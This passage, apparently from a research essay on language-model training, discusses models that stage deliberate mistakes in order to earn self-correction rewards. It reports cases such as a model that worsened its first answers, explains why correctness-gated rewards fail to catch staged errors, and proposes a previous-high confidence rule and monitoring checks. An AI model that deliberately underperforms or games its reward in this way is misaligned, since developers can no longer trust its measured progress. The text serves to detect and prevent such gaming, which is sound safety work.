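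Abbasloo and Cheng, however, report seeing the exploit in their own code, where a model made its first answer worse so that it had something to correct. They therefore checked that their final models' first answers had not got worse. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. When they trained Gemma with the self-correction bonus, it reached only 32.9%, about four points lower than with their other training methods. The model could have been making its first answers worse on purpose, but the shortfall could also have come from the first half of that training, which rewarded only the second answer and kept the first close to the original model's. The result also varied considerably between training runs.

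These experiments reward whole answers, so their results may not apply to a mistake within a solution. Such a mistake could be easier to set up, because a false sum and its correction take only two lines and leave the final answer unchanged.

Rewarding desirable behaviour only when the answer is correct, a common safeguard, would not prevent this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, proposes it as the remedy for a run in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model earned points for desirable behaviour without getting more answers right. A solution with a staged and corrected mistake still has a correct answer, so it would earn the points.

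A rule from *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) would work better. It rewards a step only if the step raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous high. Suppose confidence starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2 after a mistake, and rises to 0.6 after the correction. The correction earns credit for the 0.1 gain over the previous high, not the full 0.4 rise, so making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it earns nothing extra. A genuine correction also earns credit only for new progress, the same as the clean solution would earn for reaching that point.

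*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) offers some reassurance about judges that are part of the model they assess. Its model criticises its own steps as it reasons, and extensive inspection found no evidence of reward hacking. The model marked 23% of its steps as wrong, close to the estimated true share of 19.1%. These figures show that its criticism was roughly realistic, but not whether any of the mistakes were staged.

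Before using a repaired judge in training, a developer can compare the total rewards it gives the clean and recovered versions. If the recovered version often earns more, the reward rule needs changing. During training, the developer can track how often the model makes and corrects mistakes on easy problems it used to solve cleanly, and compare this with a run that gives no credit for corrections. If corrected mistakes rise only in the run with credit, without a similar rise in uncorrected ones, that would be the clearest sign that the model is staging mistakes.
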